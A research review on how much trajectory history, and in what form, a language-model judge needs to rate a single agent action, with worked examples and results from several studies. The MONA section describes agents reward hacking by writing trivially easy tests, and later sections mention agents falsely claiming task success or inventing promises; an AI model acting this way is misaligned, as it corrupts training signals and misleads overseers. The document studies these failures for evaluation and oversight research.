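# How trajectory context and presentation affect a language-model judge's rating of a single agent action

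## What does a step judge rate, and when should context change the rating?

A language-model agent works on a task by taking actions. It issues a command, reads what its environment returns (such as a file's contents, a web page, or an error message), and uses that observation to choose the next command. A trajectory is the ordered record of the actions and observations in one attempt at a task. A step is one action, together with the agent's written reasoning for it where available. A step judge is a language model that rates a single step with a number such as 0.7 or a label such as "good".

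A judge needs some context to rate a single action. For example, whether deleting a file was sensible depends on what the file was and what the agent had learned by then. Whoever sets up the judge therefore has to decide how much of the trajectory to include in its prompt, and in what form, and that decision may also affect the rating.

Researchers define a step in slightly different ways. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, defines a trajectory as an instruction followed by steps, each of which pairs a screenshot with the agent's thought and action. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgments on agent tasks, uses "spans" instead of steps, and a span that calls a tool includes the tool's result. This difference affects ratings because a judge that sees a tool call with its output already has evidence of how the action turned out. The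 narrower definition, in which the step ends with the action and the resulting observation counts as part of what happened afterwards, is more useful for studying context.

### Why developers want ratings of single steps

Most of the demand for step ratings comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by letting it attempt tasks and making the behaviour that earned reward more likely. The simplest reward is given once, at the end, for success or failure. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a reward gives every action in the trajectory the same credit. This problem gets worse as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns and gives an example in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions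 after it. Step ratings let the training procedure treat the wrong call differently from the correct actions.

A second reason comes from AI safety. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worked at Google DeepMind on what they call multi-step reward hacking: the agent earns a high reward through a strategy its designers would not want, and at least two of its steps were jointly necessary for that reward and individually insufficient. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it passes later rewards back to earlier actions. In a state $s_i$ it looks for the policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) that satisfies

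$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big( r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for one action, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ discounts rewards that come later. An early action that rigs a later evaluation collects its payoff through the sum. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the sum and puts a rating in its place:

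$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\big( r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) \big).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. The optimization covers only the current step, so all the foresight has to come from the overseer.

One of the MONA experiments contains a step judge in the full sense. An agent first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. A fixed language model rates the tests. It gives each test 1 point if it is both valid and correct, 0.3 if it is only one of the two, and 0 otherwise, then averages the points. It does not check whether the tests cover the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivially easy tests because they made the later coding reward easy to get, and its code did badly on held-out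 tests. Under MONA, with the same ratings, the agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Step ratings alone did not prevent the hack, so it mattered that MONA did not pass the later coding reward back to the test-writing step.

In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues require that the overseer's approval not depend on observed consequences of the action. When they broke that rule in a second task, by letting a frozen model finish the episode and using the result as the approval, the reward hacking returned. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when a learned model supplies the approval in a small gridworld task. The published reference runs show reward hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA with ideal approval. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no hacking, but the agent did what its designers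 intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with ideal approval. Heath, an independent researcher, attributes the shortfall to too little optimization. The training runs were very short, so they are weak evidence of how good a learned rater could be.

The MONA paper says that the method does nothing against a hack that fits inside one step, probably reduces performance somewhat, and was unnecessary for the systems of the time. The method also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer. But it shows how much training can depend on a step rating. If the rating is the only source of foresight, any change in it caused by formatting the history differently will also change the training signal, and no later reward will correct that change.

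### What goes into a rating

It helps to write the rating as a function of three things:

$$J(q,\, v(h),\, a).$$

The action under judgment is $a$, and the question is $q$. The recorded history $h$ is the whole trajectory, including what came after $a$. The view $v$ determines which part of $h$ the judge receives and in what form. A context effect is the change in $J$ when only $v$ changes.

Two views come up again and again, and Liu and colleagues define both exactly. Let $o_t$ be the observation the agent had before it took action $a_t$. For an action at position $t$,

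- the prefix view is $(o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_t,a_t)$. It ends with the rated action and leaves out even the observation that the action produced;
- the hindsight view is $(o_0,a_0),\dots,(o_t,a_t),\dots,(o_T,\text{no action})$, the trajectory to its end.

Intermediate views show the prefix plus the observation immediately after the action, or the prefix plus a quarter of the remaining steps. In the wider sense, any view that includes something that happened after the action is a hindsight view. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, neither the prefix view nor the hindsight view contained the agent's private reasoning or the environment's success label, though the last observation could still reveal the outcome. MONA requires the prefix view, or something close to it.

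A step judge's rating depends as much on the question it is asked as on what it is shown. A value question is about how likely the task is to succeed after the action, while a progress question is about whether the action itself helped. Liu and colleagues worded the progress question as "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?", and added that later failure does not erase earlier progress and that later success does not make a needless detour useful. The judge they studied most closely saw the whole trajectory in both cases. It scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked the value question, but 0.36 higher when asked the progress question.

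MONA's approval term doesn't fit either question perfectly, because it concerns an improvement in prospects, while the value question concerns their level. This distinction doesn't affect a choice among actions in one state, since the prospects before the action are the same for all of them and subtracting them leaves the top-rated action unchanged. It can affect comparisons across steps, because a routine action in a nearly finished task has a high value even though it may have improved nothing.

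### When the rating should move

To illustrate the test with an invented example, suppose an agent has to fix a bug that makes an online shop slightly overcharge customers with a fixed-sum discount. The agent's trajectory has 12 steps.

| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the repository | File names, among them `discounts.py` and `cart.py` |
| 2 | Runs the test from the bug report | Failure: the total is 0.40 too high |
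| 3 | Edits `discounts.py`, the wrong file | Confirmation |
| 4 | Runs the test again | The same failure, with the same long log |
| 5 | Searches for the code that computes totals | A match in `cart.py` |
| 6 | Opens `cart.py` | A function that adds tax and then subtracts the discount |
| 7 | Reverts the edit to `discounts.py` | The original file |
| 8 | Opens the pricing rules | The rule: discount first, then tax |
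| 9 | Edits `cart.py` to subtract the discount first | Confirmation |
| 10 | Runs the test again | Success |
| 11 | Runs all the tests | Success |
| 12 | Submits the change | End of the task |

Step 9, the correct edit, shows how context should change the answer to the value question. The prefix view includes the pricing rule and the faulty function, so the judge has good grounds to approve the edit but no proof that it works. Extending the view through step 11 adds two successful test runs, which are strong new evidence, so the rating should rise. If step 11 had instead revealed three broken tests elsewhere, the rating should have fallen.

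The second change starts again from the prefix view and replaces the long log at step 4 with a note that the output was the same as at step 2. This shortens the prompt but removes no information relevant to step 9, since the judge can still read the log at step 2, so the rating should stay the same.

The general rule behind both cases needs one more symbol. Let $\theta_q(v)$ be the best estimate of the answer to $q$ that a careful and competent reader could form from the view $v$ and the action. When the view changes from $v$ to $v'$, the context effect splits into two parts:

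$$J(q,v'(h),a) - J(q,v(h),a) = \underbrace{\theta_q(v') - \theta_q(v)}_{\text{justified}} + \underbrace{b}_{\text{unjustified}}.$$

A new view should change the rating by as much as it changes the best estimate of what the judge is asked to rate. If two views carry the same relevant information, the rating should stay the same. The bias, $b$, is the context effect (the actual change in the rating) minus the justified change. As an invented example, suppose that adding the test results raises the best estimate for step 9 from 0.80 to 0.95, but raises the judge's rating only from 0.75 to 0.80. The context effect is +0.05 and the justified change is +0.15, so $b$ is −0.10 because the rating rose too little. If the shortened log, which carries the same relevant information, lowers the rating from 0.75 to 0.63, the justified change is zero and all of the −0.12 is bias.

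Under this definition, a judge that overrates every action by 0.2 in every view has no context bias, though it is a poor judge. A judge that never changes its ratings is biased wherever they should have changed. Because $b$ is the change in the judge's error between two views, it does not show which rating had the larger error.

Liu and colleagues give a real case where that last point matters. In a text-based household simulator, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It took 12 steps and made a mistake along the way, putting the mug away cold at step 6 and taking it out again at step 7. The judge was JEV, a commercial "decision model" that returns a score instead of text. On the progress question, JEV rightly gave a pointless second look around the room a low score under all six views, between 0.23 and 0.25. It rated opening the microwave 0.20 in the prefix view and 0.76 with the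 whole trajectory. Some of that rise is justified, because the later steps show that the agent used the microwave to heat the mug. But the goal, which JEV had from the start, already called for a heated mug, and a careful reader would hardly have rated the step as low as 0.20. Part of the change therefore seems to correct a bad prefix rating, but it still counts towards $b$.

Which context is relevant to a rating depends on the question the judge is asked. Suppose the agent in the bug-fix example submitted the wrong branch at step 12 and failed. That failure should not change step 9's rating on the progress question, but it should change the rating on the value question. It is less clear by how much. Liu and colleagues hold that once the whole trajectory is visible, the outcome is the answer to the value question for every action. But if the question strictly asks for a probability over possible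 continuations, one failure does not settle it, because it is a single sample from those continuations. A study that calls a value rating made in hindsight "biased" should state which reading it uses. It is harder still to say how omitting steps 3 to 7 should affect the rating, because a mistake the agent has already repaired may still be evidence about how it will handle the remaining work.

Nobody observes $\theta$ directly. For the value question, researchers can approximate it by letting the agent continue many times from the same point and counting successes, though this takes a lot of compute. The progress question has no such count, so researchers use labels instead. Liu and colleagues derived theirs from the recorded states of the environment, marking the actions that achieved a subgoal and those that changed nothing. The cleanest evidence of bias therefore comes from pairs of views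 constructed to carry the same information, because the justified part of any rating difference is then zero whatever $\theta$ is.

The closest published version of this two-sided test varies the safety policy rather than the history. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, held agent trajectories fixed, rewrote the policy that the judge had to apply, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe on the whole trajectory. Rewrites that human annotators had certified as equivalent should not have changed any verdicts, but in the worst case they changed 9.1% beyond what reruns did. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy should have moved verdicts towards "safe", and 32% to 71% of them moved that way. Weng and colleagues note that a judge which ignored the policy would trivially pass the first half of the test and fail the second. Similarly, a step judge that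 ignored the history would pass when the rating should stay the same and fail when it should change.

### Three measures of how much ratings move

Mean shift is the average change in rating over a set of actions when the view changes. Flip rate is the share of verdicts that change, after a cut-off turns each rating into a yes or a no. Rank shift is the average number of places an action moves between two rankings of the same trajectory's actions by rating, one under each view. Liu and colleagues use rank shift with the prefix ranking as the baseline.

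Six invented actions with a cut-off of 0.5 show how far the three can come apart.

| Action | First view | Second view | Verdict | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes, yes | 1, 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | yes, no | 2, 4 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | yes, no | 3, 5 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.70 | no, yes | 4, 2 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.60 | no, yes | 5, 3 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.20 | no, no | 6, 6 |

The ratings add up to 3.0 in both columns, so the mean shift is zero. But four of the six verdicts (67%) flipped, and the rank shift is 8/6, or about 1.3 places. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the choice of view made no difference.

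This also happens with real step ratings. In the mug trajectory, JEV scored the actions with the prefix and the immediate observation, and also with a quarter of the remaining steps added. The mean shift between the two conditions, calculated from the published scores, is −0.004, but four of the 12 verdicts flip at a cut-off of 0.5, and actions move an average of 2.3 places in the ranking. This is only one trajectory and one judge, and many of the changes are probably justified, but none of them are visible in the mean.

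The usual formal definition of judge bias has the same weakness. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of scores for single answers, defines a judge as unbiased if its expected score stays the same when an answer changes only in irrelevant surface features. If this is checked as an average over many answers, a judge meets the definition whenever the increases in some scores cancel the decreases in others.

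None of the three measures distinguishes a justified change from an unjustified one. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which compares each judge's decision on noisy text with its own decision on the clean version, states explicitly that a flip rate measures stability, not correctness. A good judge may flip often between a prefix view and a hindsight view, but an equally high flip rate between two layouts of the same history would count strongly against the judge, provided that the layouts caused the flips.

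That proviso matters because judges also change their verdicts when their input stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 decide which of two fixed answers was better on some 500 prompts, then reran the identical setup, with the temperature at zero to minimise randomness. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Because this test compared answers, the 21.2% figure does not carry over to ratings of agent steps, but those ratings still need a baseline. Weng and colleagues subtract the flip rate of plain reruns from the flip rate under a rewrite and attribute only the excess to the rewrite. A study of views can do the same.

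Flips are also more common near the cut-off. In Yorke's reruns, 43.4% of outcomes changed when a separate run had given the two answers equal scores, compared with about 5% when it had shown a strong preference. The choice of cut-off can therefore matter a good deal for step ratings. Between the prefix view and the full trajectory, JEV's verdicts on the mug task flip for three of the 12 steps if a score of 0.50 counts as a no, and for five if it counts as a yes.

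## How much history does a step judge need?

Published step judges are given very different amounts of the trajectory. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) compares safety monitors for agents on long tasks, including R-Judge, which labels the last action it receives as safe or unsafe. One variant of R-Judge receives only the current step, which is the narrowest view, and another also receives up to two steps before it. Neither has a lasting memory of the task.

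In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train an agent and its judge together. For computer tasks, the judge gets more than a short window but less than a full record. It reads a text list of all earlier actions, followed by the two most recent screenshots with the rated action between them. The later screenshot shows the screen after the action, so the judge has a narrow hindsight view, not a prefix view. It can tell whether a click opened the right menu, but it can't see screens older than these two. For ALFWorld, the household simulator in the mug example, the judge gets a fuller record, with every earlier action and observation, the agent's reasoning, and the observation that followed the rated action.

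Other judges get the full prefix. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a method for locating the step that made a task fail. The method scores each step from the task description and all the steps so far, but if the input exceeds 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), it drops the oldest steps one at a time.

### Three tests of a view

With one added detail, the 12-step bug fix can show what each view leaves out. If the test log at steps 2 and 4 contained a warning that a script generates `cart.py` from a template and will overwrite any manual edit, the agent's edit to that file at step 9 would be a mistake. The table lists what a judge could establish from each view about a repeated action, a prerequisite and an earlier constraint.

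| View | Is the test at step 10 a needless repeat? | Had the agent read the faulty function before step 9? | Does step 9 ignore the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Action and the two steps before it | Probably not: an edit came just before it, but the earlier runs are out of view | Cannot tell, because step 6 is out of view | Cannot tell |
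| List of earlier actions, with the latest observation | No: the list includes the earlier runs and the edit since then | Yes, but the function's text is missing | Cannot tell |
| Full prefix | No | Yes, and the function's text is there | Yes |

The list of actions is worth including because it is short and answers most questions about what the agent did. Questions about what the agent had learned require the observations, which take up most of the space. A constraint in the task description is easier to keep, because the judge's view can repeat the description. The agent's stated reasoning may also fill some gaps ("the test failed twice before, so I will run it again"), but then the judge has to trust that the reasoning is accurate.

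The mug trajectory from Liu and colleagues contains two of these tests. The agent's first two actions were the same command, `look`, and the second returned nothing new. In the prefix view, JEV rated the first 0.47 and the second 0.25 on the progress question. A judge shown only the action would have had no reason to rate the two differently, but one earlier step was enough for JEV to do so.

JEV did much worse on the unmet prerequisite at step 6, where the agent put the mug away cold. The prefix view contained the goal and every action so far, none of which had heated the mug. JEV still gave the placement 0.79, the third-highest rating of the 12. A careful reader could have marked the step down from this view alone, so the error came from the judge rather than from missing history.

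Researchers can easily miss gaps in a judge's view when they check its ratings against those of another model with the same view. Wang and colleagues report that their computer-use judge rated 86.0% of steps correctly even before they trained it. The correct labels came from a larger model of the same family, which rated each step eight times from the same list of actions and the same two screenshots. If a screen from ten steps earlier ruled out an action, neither model could have detected this. The 86.0% figure is therefore evidence that the smaller model can read the view about as well as the larger one, but it provides little evidence about whether the view is sufficient.

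*StepShield* (2026) provides the most direct test of history length. A judge's score for catching misbehaviour early rose from 0.52 with the current step alone to 0.59 with five preceding steps, then fell to 0.55 with all preceding steps.

### Removing parts of the record

Comparing published judges doesn't isolate the effect of history, because they also differ in their models, prompts and questions. One solution is to change a single input and hold everything else fixed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge built for this purpose, which lets researchers independently vary the number of screenshots (3 to 192), the agent's reasoning, and the data about interface elements.

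Sun and colleagues ran such an experiment on OSReward, a benchmark of 1,019 trajectories of agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. Human annotators decided whether each task succeeded. The judges made the same decision, so they rated whole trajectories rather than single steps. In the standard view, a judge reads the agent's thoughts and actions at every step and sees the last five screenshots. Sun and colleagues reran twelve judges with one component removed.

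Removing the thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and flipped 22.7% of verdicts. The loss was several times larger on websites, where the text an agent typed often reveals an intention that the last few screens don't show. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and flipped 11.6% of verdicts.

These two kinds of number can be combined. A verdict of success or failure is either right or wrong, so every flip either spoils a correct verdict or repairs a wrong one. If the share spoiled is $x$ and the share repaired is $y$, then removing thoughts and actions gives

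$$x + y = 22.7, \qquad x - y = 7.2,$$

so about 15% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. The same calculation for the thoughts alone gives roughly 7% and 5%. The text history clearly helped on balance, but a substantial minority of the verdicts it changed were better without it.

Part of the reason may be that the text includes the agent's own claims of success. The judges' most common error, about two-thirds of the total, was accepting an incomplete task as finished, which Sun and colleagues attribute to judges relying on what the agent claimed. However, judges did slightly worse without the agent's thoughts, so on this benchmark the thoughts helped them more than they misled them.

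Changing the screenshots affected accuracy much less. Sun and colleagues tried the last three screenshots instead of the last five, the first one plus the last two, and screenshots without the red marker that shows where the agent clicked. None of these changes lowered average accuracy by more than half a point. Each still flipped 5% to 7% of verdicts, correcting nearly as many as it made wrong.

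It is unclear how many of those flips the screenshots caused. When Sun and colleagues resampled the same judges on the same input at a temperature of 0.7, 6% to 9% of verdicts changed. They conclude that the screenshot flip rate is no higher than the judges' own noise. But the main runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so their verdicts would normally vary less than those sampled at 0.7. Repeating the greedy run would give a fairer baseline, though Yorke's reruns at temperature zero suggest that even this baseline may be well above zero.

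For a step judge, the most useful part of the experiment is the comparison between recent screenshots with and without the text history. Adding the text to what is otherwise only the end of the trajectory gives the judge roughly the view used in *RLAnything*. The large gain from doing so suggests that a text record of older actions is worth including even when the judge can see the recent screens. The gain may be a different size for step ratings, because a verdict on the whole task depends heavily on the final state, which the last screenshots often show, while a rating of step 20 may depend on something the agent read at step 3.

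### What each step's record contains

A view that includes every step can still leave out too much. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared full and partial records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. The partial records kept every step but removed its input, such as the instructions and messages the agent had received before acting. With the whole trajectory in view, the judge had to name the step at which failure became inevitable, a task called failure localization.

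| Record | Correct step named | Correct agent or component named |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 66% |
| Without inputs | 19% | 56% |
| Without inputs or system metadata | 17% | 54% |

The metadata described the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the system's design. Chen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 76%, which is a relative gain. Accuracy rose 13 percentage points, from 0.17 to 0.30, so the judge still named the wrong step in 70% of cases with the complete record. In these runs the judge also had the correct answer to the agent's task, which many step judges don't.

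The result shows that an output can be hard to judge without its input. An agent may respond sensibly to a wrong instruction from another agent, and a judge that sees only the response is likely to blame the wrong step. The result doesn't show that a step judge needs older steps, because Chen and colleagues didn't remove any. When space is limited, including the complete input for the rated action may help more than adding one more old output, although they didn't compare the two directly.

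### Recall and paired discrimination

The experiments so far varied what the judge was shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, also varied what the judge had to check and used a better measure of whether the extra history helped.

The setting is an automated support desk that handles refund requests. A script produces correct runs: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the refund or passes the case on, and replies. A second program introduces a single fault into a correct run and replays the rest, so that all the observations come from the simulated desk. This gave 100 clean trajectories and 300 faulty ones, with 50 faults of each of six types:

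- the agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy;
- it requests the policy for an invented product code;
- it pays a refund without checking eligibility;
- it refunds the wrong amount;
- it stops too early;
- it adds an invented promise to the reply.

The first four leave the final reply unchanged from the clean run. The judge gives one verdict on the whole trajectory, faulty or not.

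The usual measure of success is recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. A judge with a high recall may simply flag a lot of runs. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run $\tau_i$ with the clean run $\tau_i^0$ from which it came. If $\hat y$ is 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it doesn't, paired discrimination over $n$ pairs is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y(\tau_i) - \hat y(\tau_i^0)\big).$$

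The score is the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that flags everything gets 0.

Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, judge runs from only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged 74% of the refunds that skipped the eligibility check, but it flagged the clean originals just as often because the request and reply were identical in both. Its paired discrimination was therefore zero. Across the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, its recall ranged from 34% to 76%, even though it could not detect any of these faults from the input it had.

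Recall varied with the kind of case in which each fault occurred. This judge tended to flag refunds, including 13 of 17 clean full-price ones, but it flagged none of the 50 clean cases that the agent had passed on because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable, or the order belonged to someone else. Fault types that occur only in refund cases therefore had high recall. When Mohammadi reran the same model and instructions on a newer version of the serving software, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

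Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, is an even clearer example. When shown every step, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean run. Its recall was 99%, but its paired discrimination was −0.01.

Comparing paired discrimination under two views shows whether the extra history makes the judge better at telling faulty runs from clean ones, which a flip rate does not show.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

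Mohammadi tested every combination of two views and two instructions. The judge saw either the request and reply alone or all the steps as well, and it had to check either the reply or each step against the refund procedure. The same 14B model judged all 300 faulty runs and their clean originals in each of the four conditions.

| View | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
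|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Check the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Check the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Telling the judge to check each step had no effect when it couldn't see the steps. When it could see them, the instruction raised paired discrimination from 0.69 to 1.00 on faults that left the reply unchanged. The judge needed the history, but how much of it the judge used depended on what it was asked.

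The fault types match two of the tests above. When the judge saw all the steps but was told to check only the reply, it flagged all 50 refunds that skipped the eligibility check (an unmet prerequisite) but only 6 of the 50 runs that repeated an order lookup. When told to check each step, it flagged every run of both types. A repeated lookup does no visible harm, so it seems reasonable that a judge would overlook it unless asked to check. Mohammadi split the results by fault type after seeing them, so the split is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

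The third row is harder to interpret because the judge was instructed to report a fault only if the reply itself gave a reason to. In 25 of the runs without an eligibility check, the agent refunded the correct amount and the reply stated it correctly, but the judge flagged all 25. Mohammadi scores these flags as successes because the runs were faulty, but they are doubtful as answers to the question about the reply. A developer who adds history to a view can't assume that the judge will ignore the parts the question excludes.

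More history also failed to fix the judge's trouble with invented promises in the reply. Paired discrimination on these was only +0.18, even when the judge saw all the steps and was told to check them. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, though the record contained no subscription. The judge went through all six steps without comparing the reply with them, approved them, and called the run clean with a stated confidence of 0.92.

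These were verdicts on whole runs, but the judge also had to name the first faulty step. In Mohammadi's original runs, the version that checked each step named the correct one for all 209 faults it detected in which the agent had carried out a faulty step. That is encouraging for step judges, but the clean runs had only six steps, and each faulty trajectory had only one fault. When a real model acted as the agent, the same configuration caught only 6 of 13 runs that a rule-based check had marked as faulty.

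The gap Liu and colleagues found between the value and progress questions is a different interaction between question and view, this time in ratings of single steps. They used 462 ALFWorld trajectories, each with at least one milestone (an action that achieved a subgoal) and at least one no-op (an action that changed nothing). JEV received the whole trajectory and rated every action.

| Question | Milestones | Other actions | No-ops |
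|---|---|---|---|
| Value: will the task succeed after this action? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Progress: did this action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

All actions in a trajectory share its outcome, so the value question is almost useless for comparing them in the hindsight view. All six judges in the study separated milestones from no-ops more clearly on the progress question.

In a prefix view, the judge doesn't know how the trajectory ends, so its answers to the value question can still distinguish a promising position from a poor one. Liu and colleagues' training runs fit this explanation, since the two questions led to similarly good agents when the judge saw only the prefix. A developer therefore has to choose the question and the view together. Adding the rest of the trajectory may improve answers to the progress question while removing most of the differences between answers to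 the value question.

### What a prefix cannot contain

No amount of earlier history can show what an action led to. A judge that approves actions before the agent carries them out cannot avoid this limit, and MONA imposes it deliberately. Liu and colleagues' comparison of prefix and hindsight views gives some idea of what seeing later steps adds.

The comparison started from states in which an agent stood at its destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. For the runs that went on to succeed, the judges rated the first action from that state on the progress question. JEV's average rating was 0.41 with the prefix and 0.59 with the whole trajectory, and the other five judges also gave higher ratings with the whole trajectory. Because all these runs succeeded, a judge that raised all its ratings whenever a task ended well would produce the same increase.

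The rankings are more informative here, because a uniform increase in ratings would leave them unchanged. Over 167 trajectories with 2,849 actions, adding the observation right after each action moved actions an average of 1.95 places from their positions in JEV's prefix ranking, and adding the full trajectory moved them an average of 3.30 places. The trajectories had about 17 actions each, and randomly shuffling 17 items moves each one about 5.7 places on average. The full trajectory therefore moved actions more than half as far as a random shuffle would.

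That is a lot of movement, but it need not all be improvement. JEV's ratings in the mug example moved in both directions.

| Action | Prefix | With the next observation | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 8: goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9: opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10: heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

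Showing JEV the next observation made its rating of the premature placement less accurate. The action rose from third to second place among the 12, while opening the microwave stayed last. Presumably the observation confirmed that the mug was now in the cabinet, and JEV took this success as a sign that the action had helped. Views that stop at the state immediately after the action, like the one in *RLAnything*, give good evidence of whether an action had its intended effect, but that effect may have been the wrong one.

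Given the whole trajectory, JEV ranked the premature placement lower, at seventh, and opening the microwave higher, at fourth. In the later steps, which a prefix ending at step 6 leaves out, the agent took the mug out again and heated it. JEV still rated the placement above going to the microwave, 0.60 against 0.50.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy against their labels for milestones and no-ops. For a trajectory with $R$ milestones, they took the judge's $R$ highest-rated actions and counted how many milestones were missing from them. They did the same with no-ops and the lowest-rated actions. Decider v1.2, an open-weight decision model, missed 36.5% of the milestones and 57.1% of the no-ops, although it was given the whole trajectory and the progress question.

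## Does a longer history hide evidence or favour recent steps?

In *StepShield*, the judge did slightly worse with all the preceding steps than with only the last five, possibly because older material makes the useful parts of the record harder to find. A judge given a long record may also rely too heavily on the most recent steps, whether or not they matter most.

### Why long trajectories get worse judgments

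Judges tend to do worse on long trajectories than on short ones, and there are three possible explanations. Long trajectories often come from harder tasks or from agents that got stuck, so they contain more mistakes, and the mistakes may be subtler. They also contain more steps to choose from. If a judge has to name the one step that ruined a task, a random guess is right 10% of the time in a 10-step trajectory and 1% in a 100-step one. Finally, the relevant evidence may be harder to find in a longer history.

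Only the difficulty of finding evidence is a context effect on a step rating, because a judge that rates one given action doesn't have to choose among candidates, and a hard task is equally hard however the trajectory is shown. A clean test therefore has to keep the task, the rated action, the question and the relevant evidence the same, and change only the amount of other material or where the evidence appears in it.

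In the bug-fix example, suppose the warning against editing `cart.py` by hand appears only in the test log at step 2, and the judge has to say whether the edit at step 9 was a mistake. An experimenter could add 40 harmless file listings at different places in the prefix.

| Version of the prefix | Steps shown | Position of the warning | Steps from the warning to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 2 | 7 |
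| 40 listings after the warning | 49 | 2 | 47 |
| 20 before it and 20 after it | 49 | 22 | 27 |
| 40 listings before it | 49 | 42 | 7 |

A careful reader would give the edit the same rating in all four versions, so any difference would be bias. If the judge did worse on all three long versions than on the original, the added material would be the cause. A judge that favours recent steps would catch the mistake most often when the warning was at position 42, and a judge that neglects the middle would miss it most often when the warning was at position 22. Replacing the listings with meaningless text of the same length would show whether the judge has trouble with length itself or with competing content. The prefix should contain no earlier scores, since these alone might influence the rating.

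### The early result: Who&When

The best-known evidence that a longer history hurts a judge's performance comes from a less controlled comparison. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. A judge had to name that step and the agent responsible for it, which is failure localization rather than the rating of a given step.

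Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures:

- All-at-once: the judge reads the complete log and names the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step: the judge receives the log one step at a time and decides whether the current step contains a mistake. The procedure stops at the first step it flags.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

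Of the three, step-by-step is the closest to a step judge with a prefix view. The table gives the share of runs in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, named the correct step, averaged over conditions with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. An algorithm designed the agent teams that produced the short logs. The other logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

| Procedure | Logs of up to 10 steps | Logs of 5 to 130 steps |
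|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-step | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Accuracy was far lower on the longer logs, but so was the accuracy of random guessing. The step-by-step method did barely better than chance on the short logs and almost twice as well as chance on the longer ones. On this comparison, the lower accuracy is not evidence that the judge had more trouble finding the error in longer logs.

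Zhang and colleagues also divided the Magentic-One logs into five levels by length (5–17, 19–29, 31–49, 51–91 and 93–130 steps). All three procedures became less accurate as length increased, and at the longest level they named the correct step in close to 0% of cases. Step-by-step declined the most. A random guess would be right 6–20% of the time at the first level and about 1% at the last, so the growing number of candidate steps could again explain much of the decline. With only 58 logs, or fewer than 12 per level on average, it is hard to tell 0% from 5%.

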